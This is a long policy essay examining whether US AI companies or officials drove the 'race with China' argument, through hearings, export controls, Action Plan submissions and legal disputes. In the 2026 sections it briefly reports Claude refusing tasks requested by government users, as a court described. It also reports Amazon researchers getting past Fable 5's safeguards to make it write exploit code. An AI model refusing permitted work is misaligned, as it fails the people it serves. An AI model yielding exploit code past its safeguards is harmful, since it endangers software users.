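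Political scientist Chaim Kaufmann's 2004 article on how the Bush administration sold the Iraq war suggests several signs that distinguish threat inflation from ordinary caution. One is claims that go beyond what disinterested experts find plausible. Another is a lower standard for evidence of danger than for evidence against it. Altman's Manhattan Project claim seems to show the first sign. The privacy argument comes close to the second, because it included Chinese state surveillance but left out China's data-protection laws. Anthropic's 2026 estimate of the American lead shows neither, since the Commerce Department had arrived at a similar figure.

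Before the Iraq war, the White House controlled the secret intelligence, so outsiders had trouble checking its claims. AI companies don't control information about China in this way, so intelligence agencies and scholars who read Chinese should be able to catch the companies' exaggerations more easily.

### Six Senate hearings

Congressional hearings are a good place to check whether officials learn the China argument from companies. Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* covers six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, read the testimony a few lines at a time, and grouped similar statements into themes. She found that industry witnesses expressed three beliefs that senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that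 American companies are advancing the nation's values and interests by building it. She calls this last belief "AI nationalism".

Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia, warned the senators against China's approach to regulation and contrasted it with America's traditional reliance on markets. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, wanted them to weigh security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that China was building AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values and asked how to promote AI that strengthens democracy and open markets.

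Leach writes that senators took up this theme after industry witnesses had laid it out, but in her quotations a senator raised it first. Coons spoke at the first hearing, Dally at the third and Gupta at the fifth. The industry witnesses she quotes from the first hearing, Altman and Christina Montgomery of IBM, were talking about protecting innovation and small companies, though they may have brought up China at some other point that day.

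The study has other limits. Leach coded the testimony by herself and did not count how often each theme came up, so the study does not show how much of the hearings AI nationalism took up. Her totals are also inconsistent. She says that 21 people testified, and her appendix lists 21, but elsewhere she writes that industry representatives made up ten of 16 participants. Ten is a clear majority of 16 but slightly less than half of 21, which matters because she describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the industry. Some of the people she places in the industry wanted strict rules, including Amodei, who asked this subcommittee for mandatory safety tests, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed a letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

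### True and self-serving

A warning may be true even if the company giving it benefits, and Liu acknowledges that some advocates of the race story have legitimate concerns. The critics have their own commitments. The AI Now Institute wants tougher antitrust enforcement, so it has a reason to find the China argument weak.

Not everyone who paid for policy work on China wanted fewer rules. According to Transformer, Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded two research organizations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking, RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It also funded fellowships that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. The foundation focused on global catastrophic risk, and people who worry about such risks generally want more control over AI companies.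 Helen Toner of the Georgetown center, quoted by Responsible Statecraft, said that anxiety about Chinese AI "should not determine the course of AI regulation", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that research on China exists to protect companies from rules.

Open Philanthropy nevertheless had ties to the industry. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Critics can add that safety rules may burden small companies more than large ones, so even a company that asks for regulation could be serving itself. That will sometimes be true, but if critics treat both asking for rules and opposing them as proof of self-interest, no policy a company requests by citing competition with China could count as evidence against their view.

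## The case that government led and companies followed

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, before Anthropic existed and when OpenAI had no product to sell. Such dates are the main evidence for the view that government led, and that companies learned to talk about China because the government awards contracts, grants export licences and writes the rules. Officials' power over companies that won't cooperate also supports this view.

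### Official acts from 2017 to January 2025

Most of the American alarm dates from July 2017, when China published its national AI plan. One of the first reactions Transformer records came from outside government, in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* in which the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. In February 2019 Trump signed an executive order called "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", and Defense Secretary Mark Esper made his appeal to technology companies the same year.

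The national security commission said in 2021 that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended more federal money for research, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Much of this advice came from people in the industry. Besides Schmidt, the members included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle, Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, and senior AI scientists from Microsoft and Google. All four companies sold cloud computing, which the Pentagon would need to follow the advice.

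The chip controls of 7 October 2022 are better evidence that government led. The Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them nearly two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay opposing the controls, estimates the resulting costs to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, and lists Nvidia, AMD and Intel among the companies harmed. An opponent's estimate may be high, but Nvidia plainly did not ask for controls that would reduce its sales.

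The essay traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling the chips it needs. AI safety researchers developed this idea, and at first they worried about misuse by anyone. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, contributed to a 2018 report that drew attention to computing power. By 2022 the worry had narrowed to China. Shortly before the controls came out, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave a speech linking advanced computing to national security. So the government acted first, but on an idea that someone at an AI company had helped to spread.

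After ChatGPT's release, officials adopted stronger versions of the race story. In January 2025, Axios reporters quoted by Transformer wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior people "came back to China". Two months earlier, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, was also an adviser to Alex Karp of Palantir.

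On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. His party had promised this in its platform the previous July, so Alexandr Wang's newspaper advertisement, which ran on 21 January, can't have prompted it. On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order told officials to find and undo measures that stood in the way, and to write what became the AI Action Plan. It did not mention China, but David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, made the connection when he said that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

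### People who moved between companies, funders and government

Some of the people involved had ties to more than one side, which makes it harder to say whether government or companies led. Jason Matheny studied existential risk at Oxford, ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), served on the national security commission and then worked in Biden's White House. Tarun Chhabra went from CSET to the Biden White House and later to Anthropic. Transformer, citing *WIRED*, counts both among the people whose work led to the chip controls. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation helped pay for CSET, was also an early backer of Anthropic, according to The Cairo Review.

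Chhabra worked on the controls before he joined Anthropic, which fits the view that the company adopted an existing government policy. Amodei's change of mind fits it too. In 2017 he warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By October 2024 he was recommending that democracies block their adversaries' access to chips, which Washington had been trying to do for two years. He credited his "entente strategy" to a draft from RAND, which Matheny ran by then. Amodei may simply have found the argument convincing, or have been reacting to Chinese progress. But in this case the policy and much of the thinking behind it came before the company's campaign.

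The careers of officials in Trump's administration point less clearly in one direction. Michael Kratsios worked for the investor Peter Thiel, became the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, went to Scale AI, and returned in 2025 as the president's science adviser. He was making federal AI policy before Scale hired him, so he could be called either an official who spent time in industry or an industry figure who spent time in government. Sacks came straight from venture capital and had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI.

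Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent also each donated $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Altman and Karp each gave the same amount personally. These donors disagree about policy, so their equal donations look more like payment for access than for any particular decision.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Once officials treat AI as a matter of national security, they can use powers on AI companies that they seldom use on other American businesses. Anthropic had campaigned about China as hard as any company, and in 2026 the government used such powers on it twice.

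The first was the dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms already banned mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous warfare when the Pentagon, after 18 months of vetting, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, and on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous warfare.

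Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days. If Anthropic still refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government business. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential. Hegseth also told Amodei that the department "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. Competition between AI companies strengthened the department's position because each company knew a rival could replace it.

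Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. The department relied on two statutes, which is how Anthropic could win in one court and lose in another:

| Legal basis | Ruling | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on supply-chain risk in defence systems | Judge Rita Lin struck the designation down on 27 August 2026 | The government's case rested on a four-page memo, most of its actions came before the memo, and it was punishing Anthropic for criticism |
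| 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on supply-chain risk in federal purchasing of information technology | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on 25 September 2026 | The department had reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed, and acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

In the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also cited a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. Lin took a milder view of one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.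 She noted that the government now conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Even Lin agreed that the department could buy its AI from whomever it liked, and by October the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The government set the terms, and Anthropic's tough line on China did not protect it. But Anthropic was not following the government when it gave up a $200 million agreement and sued. The other vendors Hegseth mentioned are better examples of companies that followed.

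### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality that quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone.

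Officials gave their reasons piecemeal. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that Lutnick's letter contained no details of the security concern. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) recounts that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told officials about this. A senior official then blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

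Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reports. He would not say whether Jassy had called. Anthropic's tests cast some doubt on how serious the finding was. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

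The legal tool came from the contest with China. Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls Lutnick's letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

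It is unclear whether the law allows this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as China and Russia, yet restricted foreigners of every nationality. He also cited a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology. Export law treats the "release" of technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees the model's code or weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and the department has traditionally not counted cloud computing as an export. The department's best reply may be that access makes distillation possible, so Anthropic's own warnings about Chinese labs could help the government restrict the company.

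On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. He said the work with Anthropic had helped "strengthen America's leadership in AI". Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. These promises partly extended the work it had been doing with federal testers for nearly two years.

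Other companies could see that the government had restricted Anthropic's models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't take part.

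### What the order of events leaves unexplained

Judging by the dates, the case that government led is strongest on chips, where officials imposed heavy costs on a powerful industry before the leading AI labs had much influence. The case is weaker for earlier years, because Altman and Zuckerberg were both citing China to officials by April 2018, before Congress had set up its commission. Perhaps neither companies nor officials led at that stage, and both drew on a small group of researchers and the foundations that funded them.

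Government leadership also does little to explain what particular companies ask for. OpenAI cited China when it asked for looser copyright limits on training data. Neither the chip controls nor Executive Order 14179 called for that, but OpenAI needs a great deal of text. Facebook's argument against being broken up also served its own interests. Nvidia spent years opposing the government's chip controls, so companies were not only repeating what officials said.

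The official view of what winning means has also changed. Many of Biden's advisers feared that China would reach AGI first. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks said that America wins when "the world runs on the American technology stack". Anthropic already had an argument for the first policy, and Nvidia had one for the second. A change of government could therefore decide which company's version of the contest became official, even though each company had developed its version to suit its own aims.

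## What companies asked for in China's name

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and the largest AI companies replied by the deadline of 15 March. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to the best American ones at step-by-step reasoning. If the companies' advice depended on what China was doing, R1 should have changed some of it and led them to broadly similar conclusions, whereas if it depended on what each company sold, they would mostly have used R1 to justify requests they had already made.

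In its request for information, the White House encouraged talk of rivalry by asking for ways to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep needless burdens off private companies. The government published 10,068 replies on NITRD's page *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*. Because the White House had framed the question this way, a mention of China alone is weak evidence of what a company believed. The policies the company argued for by citing China are better evidence.

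### OpenAI's five requests

Lehane (2025), then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, signed the company's submission. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and that DeepSeek showed that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. He then asked for five things and gave a separate reason involving China for each.

Lehane began with state laws. State legislators had introduced 781 AI-related bills that year, and he wanted preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law. Under his proposal, companies could volunteer to work with a federal office that would test their models and share classified intelligence about threats. In return, they would get protection from liability and from state rules on the safety of frontier models, such as California's SB 1047. He argued that China gains from state laws because states can enforce them more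 easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

This argument has some merit, because a state cannot easily fine a Chinese developer when a Californian downloads its model. But the 781 bills covered AI of every kind, and most state bills never pass. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) pointed out that the leading companies, including OpenAI, had already promised the Biden administration most of the testing that OpenAI was now offering in exchange for legal protection. Uber and JPMorgan Chase, which are not competing to build AGI, also asked for preemption, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Companies that operate in all fifty states usually prefer a single set of rules, regardless of what China does.

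On exports, OpenAI wanted to change the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced American chips freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and a few others could buy none. OpenAI proposed to keep the tiers but move many more countries into the top one, and to coordinate global bans on Huawei's chips. Lehane used a sales term, "Total Addressable Market", for the whole world except China and its few allies. He justified the proposal by arguing that Beijing would use the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of building infrastructure abroad, to press countries into adopting Chinese AI. OpenAI would gain customers and face fewer competitors. The United States might also gain if countries that depend on American AI are friendlier to it, so the company's interest is hard to separate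 from the national one here.

The copyright request drew the most attention. American law allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission under a doctrine called fair use, but the courts had not settled whether it covers training an AI model. OpenAI wanted the government to defend fair use at home, intervening in lawsuits if necessary, and to stop other countries from imposing stricter rules on American firms. Lehane wrote that Chinese developers would use whatever data they liked. If American companies could not do the same, he warned, "the race for AI is effectively over". *The New York Times* was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, so OpenAI stood to save a great deal of money if the government agreed.

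Lehane's warning leaves out the possibility of paying for data. More than 400 people in Hollywood, including Ben Stiller and Cynthia Erivo, told the White House that AI companies could negotiate licences as other industries do. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* calls it "absurd" to suggest that paying for data would lose America the race. (Platformer's writer discloses ties to both Anthropic and *The New York Times*.) Licensing does take time as well as money, and Google complained to the White House of long and unpredictable negotiations. People with no model to sell have also defended fair use on grounds of national leadership. In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, Sag (2025), a law professor at Emory University, urged the government to be ready to act if the courts ruled against fair use. The case for fair use may be good, but OpenAI offered no evidence that America would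 lose the race without it.

For infrastructure, OpenAI wanted tax credits, loans, government commitments to buy computing power, and a law to speed up the construction of transmission lines, which can take ten years or more. It also suggested a national-security waiver from environmental review. Lehane wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting for AI projects, and would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party if America was slow. He gave no example of an investor weighing that choice. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, and it needed power, permits and capital for it.

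Finally, OpenAI asked the government to buy more AI. Lehane said China was making progress toward ambitious targets for AI in its public administration and military, while American agencies took 12 to 18 months to approve cloud software that private companies could approve in one to three. He proposed faster approval for suppliers that met certain criteria. One possible criterion was having their own model in the top 20 on a recognized test, which would favor OpenAI over companies that resell other companies' models. The delays he described are a real problem regardless of China's progress in AI.

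All five requests would have helped OpenAI, and R1 had prompted few of them. Lehane told the White House that the proposals came from OpenAI's *Economic Blueprint*, published a week before R1 appeared, except for the copyright proposals, which were "updates" to it. R1 changed OpenAI's arguments more than its requests. This doesn't prove bad faith, since a company that already feared Chinese competition would naturally treat R1 as confirmation.

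### What other companies learned from DeepSeek

Each company drew a lesson from R1 that suited it. Anthropic (2025) had tested the model and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious. Anthropic concluded that the government needed to be able to test powerful models quickly. Meta, whose Llama models anyone could download, concluded that America must not restrict open models. As Platformer observed, OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before most people had heard of it.

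Google relied on China least. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) speaks mostly of global competition in general. Microsoft's submission, as summarized in Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), asked for faster permits, a stronger grid and access to data, and the company made its case on exports separately in Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. The requests line up closely with what the companies sell:

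| Company | Main requests | Reason given | Commercial position | Same request before R1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Preemption, fair use, lighter chip-export rules, easier challenges to patents | The American lead is "not assured", and Chinese owners are getting more US patents | Trains models on public data and sells cloud computing worldwide | Partly. It had defended fair use for AI training in 2023, but the diffusion rule was new |
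| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls, federal testing of models, 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 | Controls slow China down, and R1 was willing to help with biological weapons | Sells models rather than chips, and competes with Chinese labs | Yes. Amodei asked for testing in 2023 and chip restrictions in 2024 |
| Meta | No export controls on open models, an executive order declaring training fair use | Chinese open models would otherwise become the world's standard | Gave models away and earned its money from advertising | Yes, for open models |
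| Microsoft | No caps on chips for friendly countries, a stronger grid, more public data | Countries that cannot buy American will buy Chinese | Builds data centres in dozens of countries | Yes, in general terms |
| Amazon | Faster approval of nuclear power and transmission lines, more use of the cloud by federal agencies | Keeping the United States competitive | Sells cloud computing, including to the government | Probably. It had long sold cloud services to federal agencies |

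Microsoft was unusually open about its interest. On 3 January 2025, more than two weeks before R1, Microsoft's *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025) described a race with China to spread technology abroad, which the fastest mover would probably win. It cited real evidence from telecommunications, where Chinese subsidies had helped Huawei's equipment become the backbone of many countries' networks. In February, Microsoft called the diffusion rule a "gift" to China's AI sector, because countries such as Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates would look elsewhere if they could not count on American chips. It added that its own ability to keep investing, at $80 billion that year, depended partly on exports.

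Microsoft's idea of winning also fits its business. In an August letter, Microsoft (2026) argued that American leadership would depend on a strong, open ecosystem that spreads AI into every sector, rather than on one frontier model. A cloud company can earn money whichever model its customers choose. Anthropic, which earns its money from frontier models, focuses much more on who has the best one.

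Google brought up China when it asked for easier ways to challenge patents. The number of new US patents going to Chinese owners had risen by more than 30 percent in a year, and Google warned that foreign companies could use patents granted by mistake to block American AI. It cited a 2013 estimate by the researcher Shawn Miller that the patent office's error rate for software-related technologies may be nearly 40 percent. That is a good reason to make bad patents easier to challenge, whoever owns them. Google could use the same procedure against American patent owners.

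Meta's case is the most revealing because its business later changed. In 2024 the company told a Commerce Department agency that restricting open models would let other countries take the lead, as The Decoder's *Meta continues to advocate for open source AI* reports. That November, Meta's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) predicted that the world would settle on a standard for open models whether or not America took part. R1 strengthened this argument because people around the world were now adopting an open Chinese model. In March 2025, Meta told the White House that open models were essential to winning the race. Platformer noted that Meta did not mention researchers' use of Llama to build applications for the Chinese military.

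In April 2026 Meta released its new flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model, which The Next Web (2026) called a break from the company's Llama heritage. Chinese open models were no less of a threat than before. In August Meta returned to open models with Glimmer, a series trained on Muse Spark's outputs. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) suggests that Meta may have been trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. China may have contributed to the return, which came within weeks of Kimi K3 reaching frontier level, but it does not explain why Meta closed Muse Spark. A company can defend the right to publish models without publishing all of its own, but if open models were essential to beating China in March 2025, it is strange that Meta kept its best one closed a year later.

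Some groups with no models to sell agreed with Meta. According to Just Security's comparison of the submissions, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, wanted America to stay at the frontier of open models, as did two research centres, the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown's CSET. They feared that Chinese models would otherwise spread authoritarian values in developing countries. Their agreement makes Meta's argument more credible, but it doesn't show why Meta made it.

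### What the Action Plan adopted

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan contains more than 90 federal actions, according to the law firm Katten's summary, *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*. Most are instructions to the government itself, as AGORA's archive entry for the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) notes, so the plan imposed little on companies.

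Much of the plan matched what the companies had requested. It promised faster approval for data centres, which nearly all of them wanted. It told the Commerce and State departments to help industry sell complete packages of American hardware, models and software to friendly countries, much as OpenAI and Microsoft had hoped. It also backed open models. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) found this unexpected because some members of the administration thought China was benefiting from shared American knowledge. The plan's passage on open models, reproduced in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models*, argues that start-ups can use them without depending on a single supplier, and that businesses and governments often can't send their sensitive data to a supplier.

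Companies with different aims welcomed America's AI Action Plan. Amazon said the plan's initiatives "closely align" with its own efforts and investments. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its submission. It praised the parts on safety testing but still wanted strict export controls and rules requiring developers to be open about how they build their models.

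OpenAI did not get everything it asked for either. The plan left out copyright, the subject of OpenAI's most dramatic warning. Trump still made the argument in his speech launching the plan, saying that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article their models learned from and that China was not paying. Preemption needed an act of Congress, as OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote.

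These matches do not show that the submissions changed anything. Officials received more than 10,000 replies, so they would have found it hard to put anything in the plan that nobody had requested. The companies had also asked for things the administration already favoured. Lehane endorsed a sovereign wealth fund and other ways of paying for data centres as ideas "already proposed by this Administration", and Anthropic commended Trump for making energy a priority from his first day. Platformer wrote that officials had made it quite clear before the deadline what they would support and forbid.

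Anthropic seems to have followed the government in how it argued while keeping its own view of what should be done. It presented its longstanding concern with safety almost entirely as a matter of national security, and Platformer compared it to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter.

A request that officials had resisted until a company persuaded them would be better evidence of influence. The case of open models comes closest, because there were doubts within the administration. But Meta was one of several organizations asking for the same thing, and the published record doesn't show which of them, if any, persuaded officials.

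### OpenAI from licensing to electricity

OpenAI's views on regulation changed more than any other company's. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. By August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests but no licence. In March 2025 the company asked the federal government for a voluntary arrangement and for protection from laws like SB 1047. On 8 May 2025 Altman asked the Senate Commerce Committee for regulation that would not slow companies down.

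An honest executive could have changed his mind in this way because of China. A licence that delays a model by three months matters little if the nearest foreign competitor is more than a year behind, as Wang said Chinese models were in 2023, but it matters much more if the competitor is close. But OpenAI turned against SB 1047 five months before R1, so R1 can't have started the change. The steady improvement of Chinese models throughout 2024 may have contributed to the change, and the company's growth may have too. By March 2025 ChatGPT had more than 400 million users, and OpenAI had much more to lose from a delay. A new president who disliked AI regulation took office in January 2025, which may help explain what OpenAI said that March and May, but not its opposition to SB 1047 the year before.

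OpenAI has been more consistent on electricity. It published proposals for AI infrastructure in November 2024, before R1, repeated the main points in March 2025, and wrote to the White House again that October. By then it had better evidence. Lehane (2025) wrote to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. He called the difference the "electron gap" and proposed that America build 100 gigawatts a year, about twice what it added in 2024.

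Unlike the warning about copyright, this argument rests on figures that anyone can check. They show that China builds power stations much faster than America does, but they cover new capacity for every purpose, including factories and homes, and don't show how much of the electricity goes to AI. Whether the gap matters depends on whether electricity limits AI in the United States. Google had told the White House in March that a lack of new energy supply was the main near-term constraint on AI infrastructure. Microsoft testified to the Senate Commerce Committee in May that data centres needed federal help to expand and modernize the grid.

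Anthropic also wanted more electricity, but it was worried about more than China. It feared that American developers would move abroad for cheap energy and expose their models to theft, and the articles it cited were about the Middle East.

OpenAI was asking for help with its own costs. Lehane requested tax credits for data centres and AI servers, grants and loans for manufacturers, and a national reserve of copper and other materials. His letter also reported Stargate's progress toward 10 gigawatts. An adviser with no stake could look at the same figures and recommend building more power stations, but it is less clear that they would want taxpayers to help pay for the data centres.

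### Monopolies and national security

Google has cited national security both to oppose its own breakup and to support curbs on a dominant company. In November 2024, after a court had found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, the Justice Department proposed that the company sell its Chrome browser. Google replied that the proposal would damage America's technological leadership, and by March 2025 it was also saying that the proposal would harm national security. Zuckerberg had prepared a similar argument for Facebook seven years earlier.

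That same month, in its reply to the White House, Google asked the government to rely less on "insecure legacy vendors" and to consider measures against anticompetitive licensing and bundling. It said depending on a few old suppliers posed an unacceptable risk to national security. Google did not name anyone, but the obvious candidate is Microsoft, which sells a great deal of software to federal agencies and competes with Google in cloud computing.

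The two positions can both be true. A large company may do valuable research, and a government may still be unwise to depend on a single supplier. Chinese hackers had broken into American officials' email through Microsoft's systems in 2023, so Google had a point. But the dominant company was a national asset in one argument and a danger in the other, and both conclusions were good for Google.

Judge Amit Mehta declined to order the sale of Chrome in September 2025, largely because Google had not used the browser to impose its illegal restraints. The security argument does not appear to have decided the case.

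Concern about the race also affected competition policy. The Action Plan urged the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, to show more restraint on AI. In Insurance Journal's *Trump's AI Plan Urges Lighter Touch by FTC in Win for Microsoft* (2025), the antitrust professor John Lopatka says this was "bound to benefit" Microsoft, which the commission was then investigating. PYMNTS reports that Mistral, a French AI company trying to compete with the American giants, had asked the White House to continue antitrust enforcement so that smaller firms would have a chance.

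### Requests that cost the company making them

Some of the companies' proposals look expensive for them, though a few are less so on inspection. This matters because if companies always asked for what helped them, the China argument would be little more than a way of presenting their interests.

Microsoft wanted the government to keep the diffusion rule's strict security standards for data centres and give the Commerce Department more money to enforce them. Meeting the standards would cost Microsoft something, but Meyer notes that they would also shut out small competing data-centre operators in Asia and the Middle East that don't ask who is renting their machines.

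Anthropic asked for controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for sale to China under the existing rules. It also proposed reducing the number of advanced chips that countries in the diffusion rule's middle tier could order without review. The limit was 1,700 chips, worth about $40 million, and Anthropic thought smugglers could exploit it. Both may be good policies, but they would have cost Nvidia far more than Anthropic, which sells no chips.

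As part of its plan for training workers, OpenAI did suggest requiring AI companies to give public universities meaningful amounts of computing power, which would have cost it money. It named no quantity and gave the idea a few lines in a 15-page submission. Anthropic went further on safety, telling the White House that developers like itself "should be required" to test their models if evidence showed critical risks to national security. The proposal was conditional and weaker than the mandatory tests Amodei had requested in 2023, but it was unwelcome to an administration that had just revoked Biden's order on AI.

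The clearest case is Anthropic's own decision in September 2025 to stop selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, including subsidiaries in other countries. No law required this, and Anthropic later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. It may have hoped to make distillation harder, and a company that wants Washington to restrict China looks better if it restricts its own sales first. But Anthropic accepted a sure loss of revenue for uncertain benefits, which is good evidence that it believed what it said about China, though not that it was right. The decision also did little to protect Anthropic in Washington, where the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk less than six months later.

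## State AI laws and federal oversight: whether the argument changed the outcome

OpenAI could ask the White House for preemption of state AI laws, but only Congress could grant it, and state legislators kept passing them. Between 2024 and 2026, two governors, the Senate and the president each decided on measures that companies or their allies said would affect the race with China. The China argument changed one of these decisions only if the decision-maker took it seriously, and it should also explain the result better than other pressures at the time.

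### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules and caused serious harm.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He argued that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate frontier models because AI mattered so much to American competitiveness and national security. This was a milder form of the China argument than the one on the website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for. According to Transformer, the website also urged Californians to contact their assembly members. Any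 pressure this produced made little difference, because both houses passed the bill comfortably. Not all AI companies opposed the bill, and Anthropic told the governor that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used for risky purposes, so a dangerous small, specialized model could escape the rules. He did not mention China. He also wrote that California might well be right to act alone while Congress did nothing, which was the opposite of OpenAI's advice.

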